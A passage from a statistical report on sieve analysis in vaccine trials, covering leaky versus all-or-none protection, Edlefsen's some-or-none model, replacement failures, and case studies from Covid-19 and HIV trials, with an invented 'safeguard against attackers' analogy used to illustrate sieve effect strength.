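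The results of Gilbert's simulations of uneven protection also depended on how common infection was. According to Shao, the bias in the odds ratio reached 20% when more than 70% of unvaccinated participants became infected and one strain was three times as common as the other. False sieve effects also appeared too often. Gilbert considered the usual methods generally adequate because fewer than 10% of unvaccinated participants reach the endpoint in a typical efficacy trial.

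Shao later measured the error in more detail. He simulated trials of vaccines that were leaky, all-or-none or a mixture of the two, each with a true efficacy of 75% against both types, and analysed them with a standard model that assumes leaky protection. The errors were largest for the more common type when protection against it was all-or-none. In that case, the model overestimated efficacy by less than one percentage point when 10% of the control arm was infected, about four points at 50%, and more than ten points at 90%.

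Even an error of four points can mislead in a large enough trial, because enlarging a trial narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias. In simulated trials where half the control arm was infected, about 2,000 people, the model's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio should have included the true value 95% of the time. In the worst case, when protection was all-or-none against the common type and leaky against the rare one, it did so only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of trials, an analyst would have found a sieve effect that did not exist.

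Shao's own model lets the vaccine make some recipients immune to a type and partly protect the rest. It kept the rate of false sieve effects at or near the intended 5%, but was less able to detect real ones. In some simulations it had only about 60% of the statistical power of a simpler model whose assumption was correct. When he applied both kinds of model to CYD14 and a sister trial in Latin America, where fewer than 10% of the control arm had dengue, the efficacy estimates differed by less than one percentage point.

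Low infection rates therefore protect well against this problem, but they leave some doubt about the assumption of a homogeneous effect. Edlefsen argued in 2014 that even a leaky vaccine violates that assumption, because it protects highly exposed people less.

### What infection times add

Investigators who know when each infection happened can compare people who were still uninfected at the same moment. They estimate a hazard for each type, which is the rate at which people still at risk catch it. When they analyse type 1, they treat anyone who catches type 2 as having left the trial on that day. In the invented two-year example, they divide the type 2 cases by the number of people uninfected at the start of the second year. The result is 240/400, or 60%, in the control group and 210/700, or 30%, in the vaccine group, which gives the correct efficacy of 50%.

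This approach also uses the participants who never become infected, so it can estimate both the odds ratio and the vaccine's efficacy against each type. *Comprehensive Sieve Analysis of Breakthrough HIV-1 Sequences*, a study of the RV144 trial, combines a test of this kind with two that compare only the infected participants.

Infection times often add little to a sieve analysis. Gilbert (2000), in *Comparison of competing risks failure time methods and time-independent methods*, found that using them did not appreciably improve estimates or tests unless the pathogen infected a large share of participants and the mix of strains shifted substantially during the trial. He concluded that HIV vaccine trials could assess protection by strain almost as well without infection times.

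In the lecture *Introduction to Sieve Analysis of Pathogen Sequences*, Gilbert (2017) notes that summarising hazards in one efficacy figure per type requires the hazard ratio between the trial groups to stay constant over time, which it typically does not, because protection wanes. Risk-based efficacy, also calculated separately for each type, does not need this assumption, but it depends on the date chosen for measuring risk.

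### A Covid-19 vaccine and the Lambda variant

Sieve analysis needs many breakthrough infections, so it is hard to use on a very effective vaccine. Rolland and Gilbert make this point about the mRNA vaccines in *Sieve analysis to understand how SARS-CoV-2 diversity can impact vaccine protection* (2021). The 8 cases in the vaccine group of the Pfizer-BioNTech trial would have been too few to divide among several variants.

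The trial of Janssen's single-dose vaccine, Ad26.COV2.S, had many more breakthrough cases. It was randomised and placebo-controlled, enrolled over 40,000 people in eight countries, and estimated an efficacy of 56% against moderate to severe-critical Covid-19. Magaret, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 484 cases in the vaccine arm and 1,067 in the control arm in *Quantifying how single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine efficacy depends on Spike sequence features*. For 1,224 of these people, they had the sequence of the virus's Spike protein, the part on which the vaccine is based. They concentrated on Latin America, where the virus was most varied. In the table, "Reference" is the early lineage of the virus, and the last column is the median time from enrolment to illness in the control arm.

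| Variant (Latin America) | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, control arm | Ratio | Days to illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 72 | 196 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Zeta | 33 | 92 | 0.36 | 45 |
| Gamma | 73 | 111 | 0.66 | 114 |
| Mu | 38 | 57 | 0.67 | 170 |
| Lambda | 43 | 45 | 0.96 | 126 |

Dividing Lambda's ratio by Reference's gives an odds ratio of 2.6. Using infection times, Magaret and colleagues estimated an efficacy of 11% against Lambda, with a confidence interval from −35% to 41%. Combined with the odds ratio, this implies an efficacy of roughly 66% against Reference. They also estimated efficacy by how much each virus's Spike protein differed from the vaccine's. It was 69% against the closest viruses, which had about six differences, and 30% against viruses among the most distant, which had almost nineteen.

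The last column of the table points to waning protection as a rival explanation. Lambda, Gamma and Mu arrived later than Reference, so people met them longer after their injection, when protection may have waned. A vaccine that worked equally well against every variant could then appear to have a sieve effect. Magaret and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting for the date of enrolment. Waning alone also fits the results poorly, because the vaccine did better against Mu than against Lambda even though Mu cases came latest.

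It is harder to say what makes Lambda different. The team found 16 positions in Spike where efficacy depended on whether the virus matched the vaccine, but 13 of these were characteristic Lambda mutations that nearly always occurred together, so a mutation that helps the virus evade the vaccine produces the same counts as one that merely accompanies it. Laboratory measurements did not resolve the matter either, because judging by how well antibodies from vaccinated people neutralised Lambda, efficacy against it should have been about 55%.

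The trial also counted illnesses, and a vaccine can prevent illness without preventing infection. Lambda may have infected vaccinated people more easily than Reference did, or it may have infected them equally often and made more of them ill. Efficacy against severe-critical disease was 83% for Reference and 62% for Lambda, but the Lambda estimate was too uncertain to provide evidence of a difference.

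### Blocked at entry or changed afterwards

The sieve metaphor assumes that the virus in a patient's sample is the one that infected them. This is a safe assumption for the Covid-19 variants because the samples were taken within 36 days of the first positive test, and a Reference virus could not plausibly have acquired all of Lambda's mutations inside one patient in that time. But HIV evolves quickly within a person, so a vaccine might change which viruses investigators find without having blocked any of them.

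Suppose an HIV vaccine prevents no infections. Sixty people in each group become infected, 40 with a type that matches the vaccine and 20 with a type that doesn't. In 15 of the vaccinated people with the matched type, the vaccine-primed immune response attacks the virus, and a mismatched mutant takes over before they give a blood sample.

| Invented trial | Matched type | Mismatched type | Total |
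|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Vaccine group, at infection | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Vaccine group, at first sample | 25 | 35 | 60 |

A sieve analysis of the samples would show an efficacy of 37.5% against the matched type and −75% against the mismatched type, with an odds ratio of 2.8. The vaccine's effect was real and differed by type, but it acted after infection. The total number of infections is a clue, because blocking matched viruses at entry would normally reduce it, whereas changing them after infection only moves cases from the matched type to the mismatched type.

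A recent HIV trial, HVTN 705, shows how hard it is to use that clue. It tested a regimen that combined a "mosaic" vaccine, designed by computer to cover many HIV strains, with a protein from one strain of subtype C. The participants were women aged 18 to 35 in five southern African countries. *Quantifying how HIV-1 envelope sequence features impact vaccine efficacy* (Juraska, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 1,080 women in the vaccine group and 1,108 in the control group who had followed the protocol. Between months 7 and 24, 54 women in the vaccine group and 65 in the control group were diagnosed with HIV. Estimated efficacy was 14.1% (confidence interval −22.0% to 39.5%), so the totals are compatible with a vaccine that blocked no infections and with one that blocked many.

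The team had virus sequences from 116 of the 119 infected women and looked for differences in the envelope protein, which HIV uses to enter cells. Most features showed none. One exception was position 364, where efficacy was 46% against viruses that matched the protein in the vaccine and −52% against the rest. This resembles the invented trial, with a deficit of matched viruses and an excess of mismatched ones. But the team had tested 138 features in that group of positions, and once they corrected for the number of tests, the result was well within the range of chance (P = 0.22).

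Juraska and colleagues found a stronger result when they studied all the viruses in each woman's sample instead of one representative. They had a median of 121 sequences per woman, so they could test whether nearly all her viruses shared a feature. Efficacy was 91.7% against infections in which at least 99% of the viruses had the amino acid leucine at position 832, and −7.0% against the others. This difference remained significant after the correction (P = 0.023). With one representative virus per woman, efficacy was 46.4% against infections with leucine at that position and −8.6% against the others, and the difference was not significant.

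Juraska and colleagues think the 91.7% efficacy more likely reflects viruses adapting after infection than the vaccine keeping out viruses with leucine at position 832. Part of their evidence is that diversity at this position within each woman was similar in the two groups. If they are right, the 91.7% does not measure prevented infections. Women in the vaccine group may have caught viruses with leucine as often as women in the control group, and some of those viruses may have changed by the time of the first sample. Neither possibility explains why position 832 should matter, since no part of the vaccine included it. The result also depends on the 99% threshold, and the team treats it as a lead for further work.

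They also counted the distinct viral lineages in each woman, since a vaccine that stopped some strains at entry might leave fewer lineages to start an infection. More than one lineage was present in 16 of 49 women in the vaccine group (33%) and 17 of 59 in the control group (29%), which gives no sign of such blocking. The count is uncertain because the women were tested for HIV only every three months, and in some of them a second lineage may have evolved from the first before the virus was detected. An earlier HIV vaccine trial, HVTN 505, had found differences between the groups' viruses and left the same question open. More frequent testing would help, because a virus sampled soon after infection has had less time to change.

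## A model of complete protection against some types only

Standard sieve analysis assumes a leaky vaccine that works to the same degree in every recipient. Edlefsen's 2012 paper instead assumes that the vaccine does nothing for some recipients, and that for the rest, protection may differ between types but never fails at random. He calls this framework "sievey-not-leaky".

### Who is protected, and against what

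The model gives each person in the intervention group a single yes-or-no variable for uptake. The share of people with uptake is p_t. For those people, a list of numbers written ω (omega) gives the chance of avoiding a failure at each exposure, with one number per type. The four invented safeguards from the start of this report look like this:

A: p_t = 0.8, ω = (1, 1, 1, 0)

B: p_t = 0.6, ω = (1, 1, 1, 1)

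C: p_t = 1, ω = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6)

D: p_t = 1, ω = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0)

Edlefsen allows only ones and zeros in the list, which excludes C and D. B is all-or-none. A is some-or-none, and its targeted types are the first three categories. If only one entry in the list is a one, he calls the intervention one-or-none.

A sieve effect requires the list to contain at least two different numbers. An all-or-none intervention has a one in every place, so it can't have a sieve effect. A some-or-none intervention always has a sieve effect, but it isn't leaky, because uptake and type together determine the result of every exposure. Extra exposures still raise the risk of failure, but only because they make it more likely that at least one is of an untargeted type.

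Because the model treats uptake as a single fact about a person, it can't describe the hypothetical vaccine from the last section that protected 75% of people against type 1 and, independently, 75% against type 2. Some recipients of that vaccine would have uptake for one type only. Edlefsen notes that the framework could include a separate response category for every possible set of targeted types, but he left the tests for that version to later work.

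### Replacement failures

In Edlefsen's model too, an exposure is an encounter that would infect an unprotected person. Each participant has the same schedule of exposures whether or not they receive the vaccine. Suppose a woman is exposed to type 1 in March and type 3 in July, and the trial ends in December. In the control arm, she becomes infected with type 1 in March, and the July exposure doesn't appear in the data because the trial records only first infections. The same happens if she gets the vaccine but has no uptake. If she has uptake and the vaccine targets only type 1, she avoids infection in March and becomes infected with type 3 in July.

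The July infection is a replacement failure. The vaccine kept her uninfected long enough to catch type 3, but did not make her more susceptible to it. The model allows any relationship between one person's exposures to different types, so people who are often exposed to type 1 may also often be exposed to type 3.

Three formulas give the counts to expect in the intervention group. Let n_cj be the number of type j failures that this group would have had without the intervention, which investigators estimate from the control arm. Let n_cG be the total for all the targeted types, and n_c0 the number of people who would not have failed at all. The replacement rate, p_2, is the share of prevented failures that a later failure replaces, and q_j is the share of those replacements that are of type j. Then

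failures of a targeted type = n_cj × (1 − p_t)

failures of an untargeted type = n_cj + n_cG × p_t × p_2 × q_j

people with no failure = n_c0 + n_cG × p_t × (1 − p_2)

People without uptake fail exactly as they would have anyway, so failures of each targeted type fall by the share p_t. That leaves n_cG × p_t people who have avoided a targeted failure. A share p_2 of them go on to fail with an untargeted type, and the others finish the trial without failing. (In the formula for untargeted types, the main text of Edlefsen's paper prints n_vG, the number of targeted failures that remain, in place of n_cG. The counts add up to the size of the group only with n_cG, and his later formulas use it.)

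The next table applies the formulas to an invented vaccine that targets type 1 and has uptake in half of its 1,000 recipients. In the last row, a fifth of the prevented infections are replaced, half by type 2 and half by type 3.

| Invented trial, 1,000 people | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | No infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vaccine | 60 | 30 | 10 | 900 |
| With the vaccine, no replacement | 30 | 30 | 10 | 930 |
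| With the vaccine, a fifth replaced | 30 | 33 | 13 | 924 |

Calculating efficacy separately for each type from the last row would give 50% for type 1, −10% for type 2 and −30% for type 3. The vaccine would seem to make people more vulnerable to types 2 and 3, although it has no effect on either. Overall efficacy would be 24%, compared with 30% if there were no replacement.

A replacement rate of one fifth, or six of the 30 prevented infections, is high for a trial like this. Only 4% of the unvaccinated group catch type 2 or type 3, so if exposures to the different types were unrelated, about one of the 30 would be replaced. The number could reach six only if a small number of people had most of the exposures to every type.

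Under all-or-none protection, a person with uptake avoids every type, so there are no replacement failures. All the failures in the intervention group come from people without uptake, who fail with the same mix of types as the control arm, however common failure is. In the last section's invented trial, type 1 circulated in the first year and type 2 in the second, and a leaky vaccine that worked equally well against both appeared to have a sieve effect. An all-or-none vaccine with 50% uptake would have halved the cases of each type, from 600 and 240 to 300 and 120.

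### What has to be true

Besides the absence of leaks, the model assumes that the intervention makes no one more susceptible, although other failures may replace the ones it prevents. Edlefsen's definition of exposure implies this, since a vaccine can't raise the chance of infection from an encounter that was already certain to infect. He warns that the assumption is unreasonable for an intervention whose estimated efficacy is significantly negative.

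Harm can be hard to tell from replacement, as the HIV vaccine trial HVTN 505 shows. *Sieve analysis of breakthrough HIV-1 sequences in HVTN 505* (deCamp, Rolland and colleagues, 2017) compared viruses from 27 vaccine recipients and 20 placebo recipients. In part of the envelope protein, viruses from the vaccine group differed more from the vaccine than those from the placebo group did, yet the vaccine had not reduced infections overall. The paper offers two explanations. The vaccine may have blocked no viruses but sped up viral evolution after infection. Or it may have blocked the viruses most similar to it while something else, possibly the modified adenovirus that delivered part of the vaccine, made infection more likely. The second explanation violates the no-harm condition, but it would produce the same pattern as a harmless vaccine whose prevented infections were all replaced.

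The model also assumes that uptake, the set of targeted types, the mix of types in circulation and the pattern of replacement all stay constant during the trial. Waning protection is the obvious way this assumption could fail. In another version of the two-year trial, each type infects only 6% of the unprotected people who are still uninfected, and the vaccine fully protects half its recipients against both types, but only for a year. With 1,000 people in each group, the control group would have 60 cases of type 1 and 56 of type 2, and the vaccine group would have 30 and 58. A vaccine that targeted type 1 alone and never waned would be expected to produce almost exactly the same counts.

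Participants' outcomes must be independent, and they are not if one participant infects another. *Comprehensive Sieve Analysis of Breakthrough HIV-1 Sequences* therefore left out a participant in RV144, the Thai trial, who had caught HIV from another participant.

Finally, uptake must be unrelated to the mix of types a person meets. Suppose a vaccine takes only in younger people, and younger people mostly meet type 1. The vaccine would then prevent mostly type 1 infections, even if it protected these people against every type. People in whom the vaccine takes can have more or fewer total exposures than others without creating a false sieve effect, as long as the relative frequency of the types is the same.

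Investigators can't confirm most of these conditions from the counts. Edlefsen argues that a difference in the mix of types is generally evidence of uneven protection only if either these conditions or Gilbert's conditions for leaky vaccines hold.

### Choosing between the models

If the conditions hold, testing for a sieve effect means choosing between two models. Under all-or-none protection, the expected mix of types among failures is the same in both groups. Under some-or-none protection, the targeted types make up a smaller share of failures in the intervention group. Edlefsen measures this difference with sieve effect strength, p_s, which is zero when the mix is the same in both groups. The tests use only each person's outcome at the end of the trial, ignoring infection dates and leaving out people who dropped out early.

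A likelihood ratio test compares how probable the observed counts are under each model, with the model's unknown quantities set to their best-fitting values. When the last row of the invented table is compared with a control arm that matches the first row, the counts are about 41 times as probable under the some-or-none model as under the all-or-none model. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, or 7.4. Edlefsen compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where values above 3.84 should occur by chance 5% of the time. The invented trial would therefore count as evidence of a sieve effect.

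Edlefsen also tried a "two-phase" version, which first estimates the natural mix of types from the control arm and then tests only the intervention group. The simplest form treats the estimated mix as exact. This raises the invented trial's ratio from 41 to about 750, even though the mix was estimated from only 100 infections. In his simulations, the one-phase and two-phase likelihood ratio tests still performed about equally well.

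Wilks's theorem, which underlies the chi-squared comparison, requires the simpler model to be a special case of the other. That is true here only if overall efficacy is zero. An intervention that prevents some failures of the targeted types and none of the others must change the mix of failures, so a some-or-none model with positive overall efficacy can't have a p_s of zero. Edlefsen had to check the test by simulation for such interventions.

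A permutation test does not rely on the theorem. The analyst shuffles people's group labels, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled datasets give a value as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real value. The test controls the rate of false alarms when the labels make no difference, but it loses some power to detect real effects.

The other approach is Bayesian. For each model, the analyst averages the probability of the data over plausible values of the unknown quantities, instead of using the best-fitting values. The Bayes factor is the average for the some-or-none model divided by the average for the all-or-none model, and a value above 1 favours some-or-none protection. Deciding in favour of a sieve effect whenever the factor exceeds 1 does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms, though the analyst can obtain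 such a guarantee by permuting the labels. Edlefsen considers the Bayesian approach most useful for estimating how strong an effect is.

Both approaches compare all-or-none protection with complete protection against one particular set of types. For a vaccine, the natural choice is the type it contains. If nobody knows which types are targeted, an analyst can compare every possible set. Five types give 30 possible sets, excluding the set of all five and the empty set, and a Bayesian analysis can assign a probability to each.

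### The simulation

Edlefsen tested these methods on simulated trials with 1,000 people in each group and a 10% failure rate in the control group. The trials included five types, and the vaccine targeted only the most common. He gave the types very unequal frequencies to imitate the amino acids found at a typical position in HIV's proteins. The targeted type made up 81.5% of infections in the control group, the next 17.1%, and the other three about 1.4% combined.

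He ran 1,000 trials for each of eleven scenarios. Two had no sieve effect and measured false alarms. The other nine had a sieve effect strength of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.5 and an overall efficacy of 0%, 20% or 50%. He could not combine an efficacy of 50% with a strength of 0.15, because no some-or-none vaccine has both. To prevent half of all infections by stopping a type that causes 81.5% of them, a vaccine must take in at least 61% of people. Covering every type would then prevent at least 61% of infections, so incomplete coverage must account for at least 23% of the infections that still occur.

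The likelihood ratio tests raised false alarms in about 5% of trials, as intended, even where Wilks's theorem does not apply. They were also good at detecting weak effects. Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether the mix of types differs between two groups, did well when the effect was moderate. The likelihood ratio tests were clearly better at the lowest effect strength, 0.15, provided replacement infections did not follow the natural mix of types.

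That proviso matters because in six of the nine scenarios, Edlefsen spread the replacements evenly over the four untargeted types, including two that almost never occur naturally. At an efficacy of zero and a strength of 0.15, those two types would cause about six of the 100 infections in the vaccine group, compared with one in 2,000 in the control group. Much of the evidence for a sieve effect would come from those two types. An even spread might suit mutations that arise after infection, but it suits infections blocked at entry less well, because the replacements then have to come from circulating viruses, most of which would be of the more common types. In the three scenarios where replacements followed the natural mix, Edlefsen reports no such advantage over the older methods.

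The samples were also fairly large by the standards of HIV vaccine trials. The simulated trials had 150 to 200 infections across both groups, whereas the RV144 analysis used viruses from 109 people and the HVTN 505 analysis used viruses from 47.

The larger limitation is that Edlefsen generated all the data from his own model. No simulated vaccine was leaky or waned, uptake never depended on type, and the tests were given the target type. The results therefore show how well the tests work when their conditions hold, but not how often they would give the wrong answer for a leaky vaccine.

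### What became of the method

The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. Edlefsen released it as a preprint in June 2012, and a version dated December 2013 has the layout of the journal *Biometrics* but no real volume number. His 2014 paper on leaky vaccines and the RV144 analysis published in February 2015 both cite it only as a preprint.

A simpler related method, "Model-Based Sieve", has been used more. Edlefsen and his colleagues had already developed it, and it assumes that the vaccine prevents no infections overall and only changes their types. It was the only competing method to match the likelihood ratio test's power in his simulations, including those in which the vaccine did prevent infections. The RV144 team used it as one of three main methods for scanning HIV's proteins position by position.

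Edlefsen had named HVTN 505 as a good test for the full framework because the trial had stopped early for lack of efficacy. He later helped analyse it, but the main results deCamp and colleagues report come from other methods. They compared the diversity of the viruses in each group and their distance from the vaccine, scanned individual positions, and trained machine-learning models to predict from a virus whether its host had received the vaccine.

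He also called for methods that could handle leaks and incomplete uptake together, and for better tests of whether a given trial meets the conditions of either framework. Shao's 2017 model partly meets the first need. In 2014, Edlefsen added that the combined methods must also allow for differences in risk between people, which he expected to take considerable modelling of exposures.

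## Dividing the remaining failures between coverage and uptake

A sieve effect shows that an intervention protects against some types better than others, but not how many of the remaining failures are due to that unevenness. Edlefsen's sieve effect strength, p_s, is the share of the remaining failures that the intervention would have prevented if it had covered every type with the same uptake.

### The formula

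Let F be the number of people in the intervention group who would fail without any intervention. The imaginary intervention protects everyone who has uptake, so it leaves

failures with complete coverage = F × (1 − p_t)

The actual intervention prevents a failure only if the person has uptake, the failure is of a targeted type, and no later failure replaces it. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall efficacy, I_E = p_t × p_cG × (1 − p_2), where p_cG is the targeted types' share of failures without the intervention. The intervention therefore leaves

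failures with actual coverage = F × (1 − p_t p_cG(1 − p_2))

Dividing the first count by the second gives the share of residual failures that would remain even with complete coverage. Subtracting that share from one gives sieve effect strength:

p_s = 1 − (1 − p_t) / (1 − p_t p_cG(1 − p_2))

Since p_t p_cG(1 − p_2) is the overall efficacy, this simplifies to

p_s = (p_t − I_E) / (1 − I_E)

Safeguard A is an invented safeguard that stops everything in three of four equal categories, but only for 80% of attackers, so p_t is 0.8 and p_cG is 0.75. Each attacker makes one attempt, so p_2 is 0 and I_E is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Then p_s is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, which means that complete coverage would halve the failures, from 400 to 200.

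The 0.5 is a share of A's 400 failures, not of the 600 attacks that A stops. Edlefsen describes p_s as the extent to which an intervention's partial efficacy is due to its sieve effect, and this wording makes the number easy to misread.

A low p_s doesn't mean the gap in coverage is small. If A were in force for only 20% of attackers, 850 would succeed, and complete coverage would prevent 50 of those successes. p_s would then be about 0.06, even though the fourth category would be as open as before. Wider coverage helps only where the safeguard is in force. Rothman and Greenland (2005) make the general point in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of a cause's effect depends on how common its partner causes are in the population.

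### Estimating the division from two arms

Investigators usually see only how many people failed in each arm and with which types, not who has uptake or which failures are replacements. Under the model, the intervention group has F × p_cG × (1 − p_t) targeted failures out of F × (1 − I_E) total failures. The targeted types' share of failures therefore falls from p_cG to p_cG × (1 − p_t)/(1 − I_E), which equals p_cG × (1 − p_s).

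Let p_vG be the targeted share of failures in the treated arm and p_pG the targeted share in the control arm, which serves as the estimate of p_cG. Then the estimators are

p_s = 1 − p_vG / p_pG

p_t = 1 − (1 − p_s)(1 − I_E)

p_2 = 1 − I_E / (p_cG p_t)

One line in the appendix to Edlefsen's paper misprints the second of these formulas, dividing 1 − p_s by 1 − I_E instead of multiplying them. For Safeguard A, the misprint gives an uptake of 1 − 0.5/0.4, or −25%. The next appendix has the correct formula.

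To try the estimators on A, suppose the control arm has another 1,000 attackers, all of whom succeed, with 250 in each category. The targeted share of failures is 750/1,000, or 0.75, in the control arm and 150/400, or 0.375, in the treated arm, so p_s is 1 − 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. Efficacy is 0.6, so p_t is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, and p_2 is 1 − 0.6/(0.75 × 0.8), or 0. The estimators also give the correct values for the invented vaccine trial in which a fifth of the prevented infections were replaced. The targeted type caused 60 of 100 infections in the control group and 30 of 76 in the vaccinated group, which gives an uptake of 50% and a replacement rate of 20%.

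An analyst can estimate p_s from the failures alone, without knowing how many people were in each arm. The other two estimates require the efficacy, and therefore the arm sizes.

There is a shorter route to p_t. The first two estimators combine to give

p_t = 1 − (risk of a targeted failure in the treated arm ÷ risk of one in the control arm)

which for A is 1 − 150/750. This is just the efficacy against the targeted types, and the model's contribution is to interpret it as uptake. Perényi and Stensrud (2024), in *Variant Specific Treatment Effects with Applications in Vaccine Studies*, work out when the same ratio, calculated for a single variant, measures a vaccine's effect on people exposed to that variant. In the basic version of their framework, one condition is that nobody meets more than one variant during the trial. Replacement failures would then be impossible. Edlefsen can allow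 them because he assumes that protection against a targeted type, where it exists, never gives way.

### When stopped attackers try something else

Suppose half of the 600 attackers whom A stops switch to a goal in the uncovered category and succeed. The failures by category become 50, 50, 50 and 550, or 700 in total, and efficacy falls to 0.3. The targeted share of failures is now 150/700, or 0.214, so p_s rises to 1 − 0.214/0.75, or about 0.71. Uptake is still 1 − 0.286 × 0.7, or 0.8. The next table adds the extreme case in which all 600 switch and succeed.

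| Safeguard A (invented) | None switch | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual failures | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Efficacy, I_E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sieve effect strength, p_s | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Uptake, p_t | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Replacement rate, p_2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The safeguard is the same in every column, and only the attackers' persistence changes. Yet p_s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the number of failures that complete coverage would prevent rises from 200 to 500 to 800. If A covered all four categories, a guarded attacker would gain nothing by switching, and 200 failures would remain however persistent the attackers were. In the last column, the safeguard prevents no failures overall and p_s equals p_t. Edlefsen proves that this equality holds for any intervention whose prevented failures are all replaced.

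A change in attackers' goals can have the same effect as switching. With 125 attackers in each of the first three categories and 625 in the fourth, A would leave 25, 25, 25 and 625 failures. The total is again 700, and the efficacy of 0.3, p_s and p_t are the same as in the middle column, although nobody switched. Only p_cG and p_2 differ. Recruiting different attackers can therefore give two evaluations of the same safeguard quite different values of p_s but the same p_t.

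Replacement seems to occur in real vaccine trials. *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines and Otitis Media* gives results from a Finnish trial of a vaccine against some types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes ear infections. Ear infections with the types in the vaccine fell by 57%, but all pneumococcal ear infections together fell by only 34%. Infections with types unrelated to the vaccine rose by 33%, with a confidence interval from a 1% fall to an 80% rise. Replacement would produce such a rise, though it could also be due to chance. Ear infections also recur, whereas Edlefsen's model counts only each person's first failure.

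### A check on the model

Because p_2 can't be negative, the model requires that

I_E ≤ p_t p_cG

When the estimates come from two arms of equal size, the left side is the number of failures prevented and the right side is the number of *targeted* failures prevented, each as a share of the control arm's failures. If the left side is larger, untargeted failures must have fallen too, which a some-or-none intervention can't cause.

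The check can expose a wrong guess about which types the intervention targets. Safeguard B covers all four categories for 60% of attackers and leaves 100 failures in each. An analyst who believed it covered only the first three would calculate a p_s of 0 and a p_t of 0.6. The bound would be 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, but B's efficacy is 0.6. The estimate of p_2 would therefore be −0.33, and the analyst would know something was wrong.

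A cruder version needs no data on the types of the residual failures. Since uptake can't exceed 1, efficacy can't exceed p_cG. An analyst who believed that B covered only the first category, which accounted for a quarter of the control arm's failures, could reject that hypothesis on seeing an efficacy of 0.6. Edlefsen suggests that this could be a screening step before fitting the models, but leaves the details to later work.

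Small violations should be expected. Safeguard A without switching sits exactly on the bound, so its estimates will exceed it by chance about half the time. For example, if 240 attackers in the treated arm chose the fourth category's goal and succeeded, instead of 250, while the covered categories still had 50 failures each, efficacy would be 0.61, above the bound of 0.60. To handle this, Edlefsen fits the whole model by maximum likelihood, which finds the permitted values that best match the counts. A large violation or a clearly negative efficacy calls for a different model. A negative efficacy makes p_2 greater than 1 and suggests that the intervention is doing harm.

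### Failures with two causes

Fuller deployment alone would prevent 150 of Safeguard A's 400 failures, and wider coverage alone would prevent another 200. Preventing the other 50 would require both, because the attackers in those cases met no safeguard and had a goal in the fourth category.

Under sieve effect strength, these 50 count as failures of uptake, because extending coverage alone would not stop them. Coverage and uptake then each account for 200 failures. Someone who started with uptake would instead attribute 250 failures, or 62.5% of the total, to coverage. The 50 count toward whichever repair comes second, because stopping them requires both.

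Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same difficulty. Rothman and Greenland give a hypothetical example in which people who both smoke and drink have 12 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. The same people would have 3 if they didn't smoke, or 4 if they didn't drink, so 75% of the cases are due to smoking and 67% to alcohol. These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes, and removing either one prevents them. For Safeguard A, the shares add up to less than 100%. Fuller deployment alone would prevent 37.5% of the failures and wider coverage alone would prevent 50%. Neither change alone would prevent the other 12.5%, because either fault is enough to cause them. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use the term "competitive action" for people who get the outcome if exposed to either of two causes or to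 both.

One response is to use a fixed order. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a risk factor's sequential fraction as the further reduction in disease from removing it after removing certain others. The order changes the individual shares but not the total. Eide and Gefeller, who introduced the idea in 1995, proposed starting with the factor that has the largest share on its own. In their example, recounted in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough cases and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%, so dust, coming second, got 10.0%. For Safeguard A, their rule would put coverage first, as p_s does. If A were in force for only 20% of attackers, the rule would put uptake first, but p_s would still put coverage first.

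Another response is to average over all the orders. For A this attributes 225 failures to coverage and 175 to uptake, the same as splitting the 50 equally. The two calculations agree for any number of causes, which is a classical result about the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) used this result to settle a conjecture about how climate modellers divide a change in climate among its causes. The overlap can be large. In the paper's example with fourteen influences on warming, the effects of introducing each one alone added up to only 77% of the combined effect.

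An average treats the causes evenly, but it is a poor guide to repairs because widening A's coverage prevents 200 failures if it comes first and 250 if it comes second, never 225. A better report would give the number of failures that need only better uptake (150), only wider coverage (200), and both (50). Readers can use these numbers to calculate the results for either order, or the average. Pearce and Greenland also consider it essential to present the separate and joint effects of two exposures, and *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for authors of medical studies, describes a table layout for doing so.

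The model's estimates of efficacy and uptake are enough to calculate the three numbers. Each formula gives a share of the control arm's failures:

needs only uptake = I_E/p_t − I_E

needs only coverage = p_t − I_E

needs both = (1 − p_t)(1 − I_E/p_t)

The ratio I_E/p_t is the efficacy that the intervention would have if it were in force for everyone. For the three versions of Safeguard A, the formulas give:

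| Repair needed (invented) | None switch | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake only | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| Coverage only | 200 | 500 | 800 |
| Both | 50 | 125 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

Switching adds failures to the second row and also removes some from the first. If half of the stopped attackers switch, fuller deployment would stop the 150 unguarded attackers with covered goals, but 75 of them would then succeed in the fourth category. To prevent those 75 failures, the developer would also have to widen coverage.

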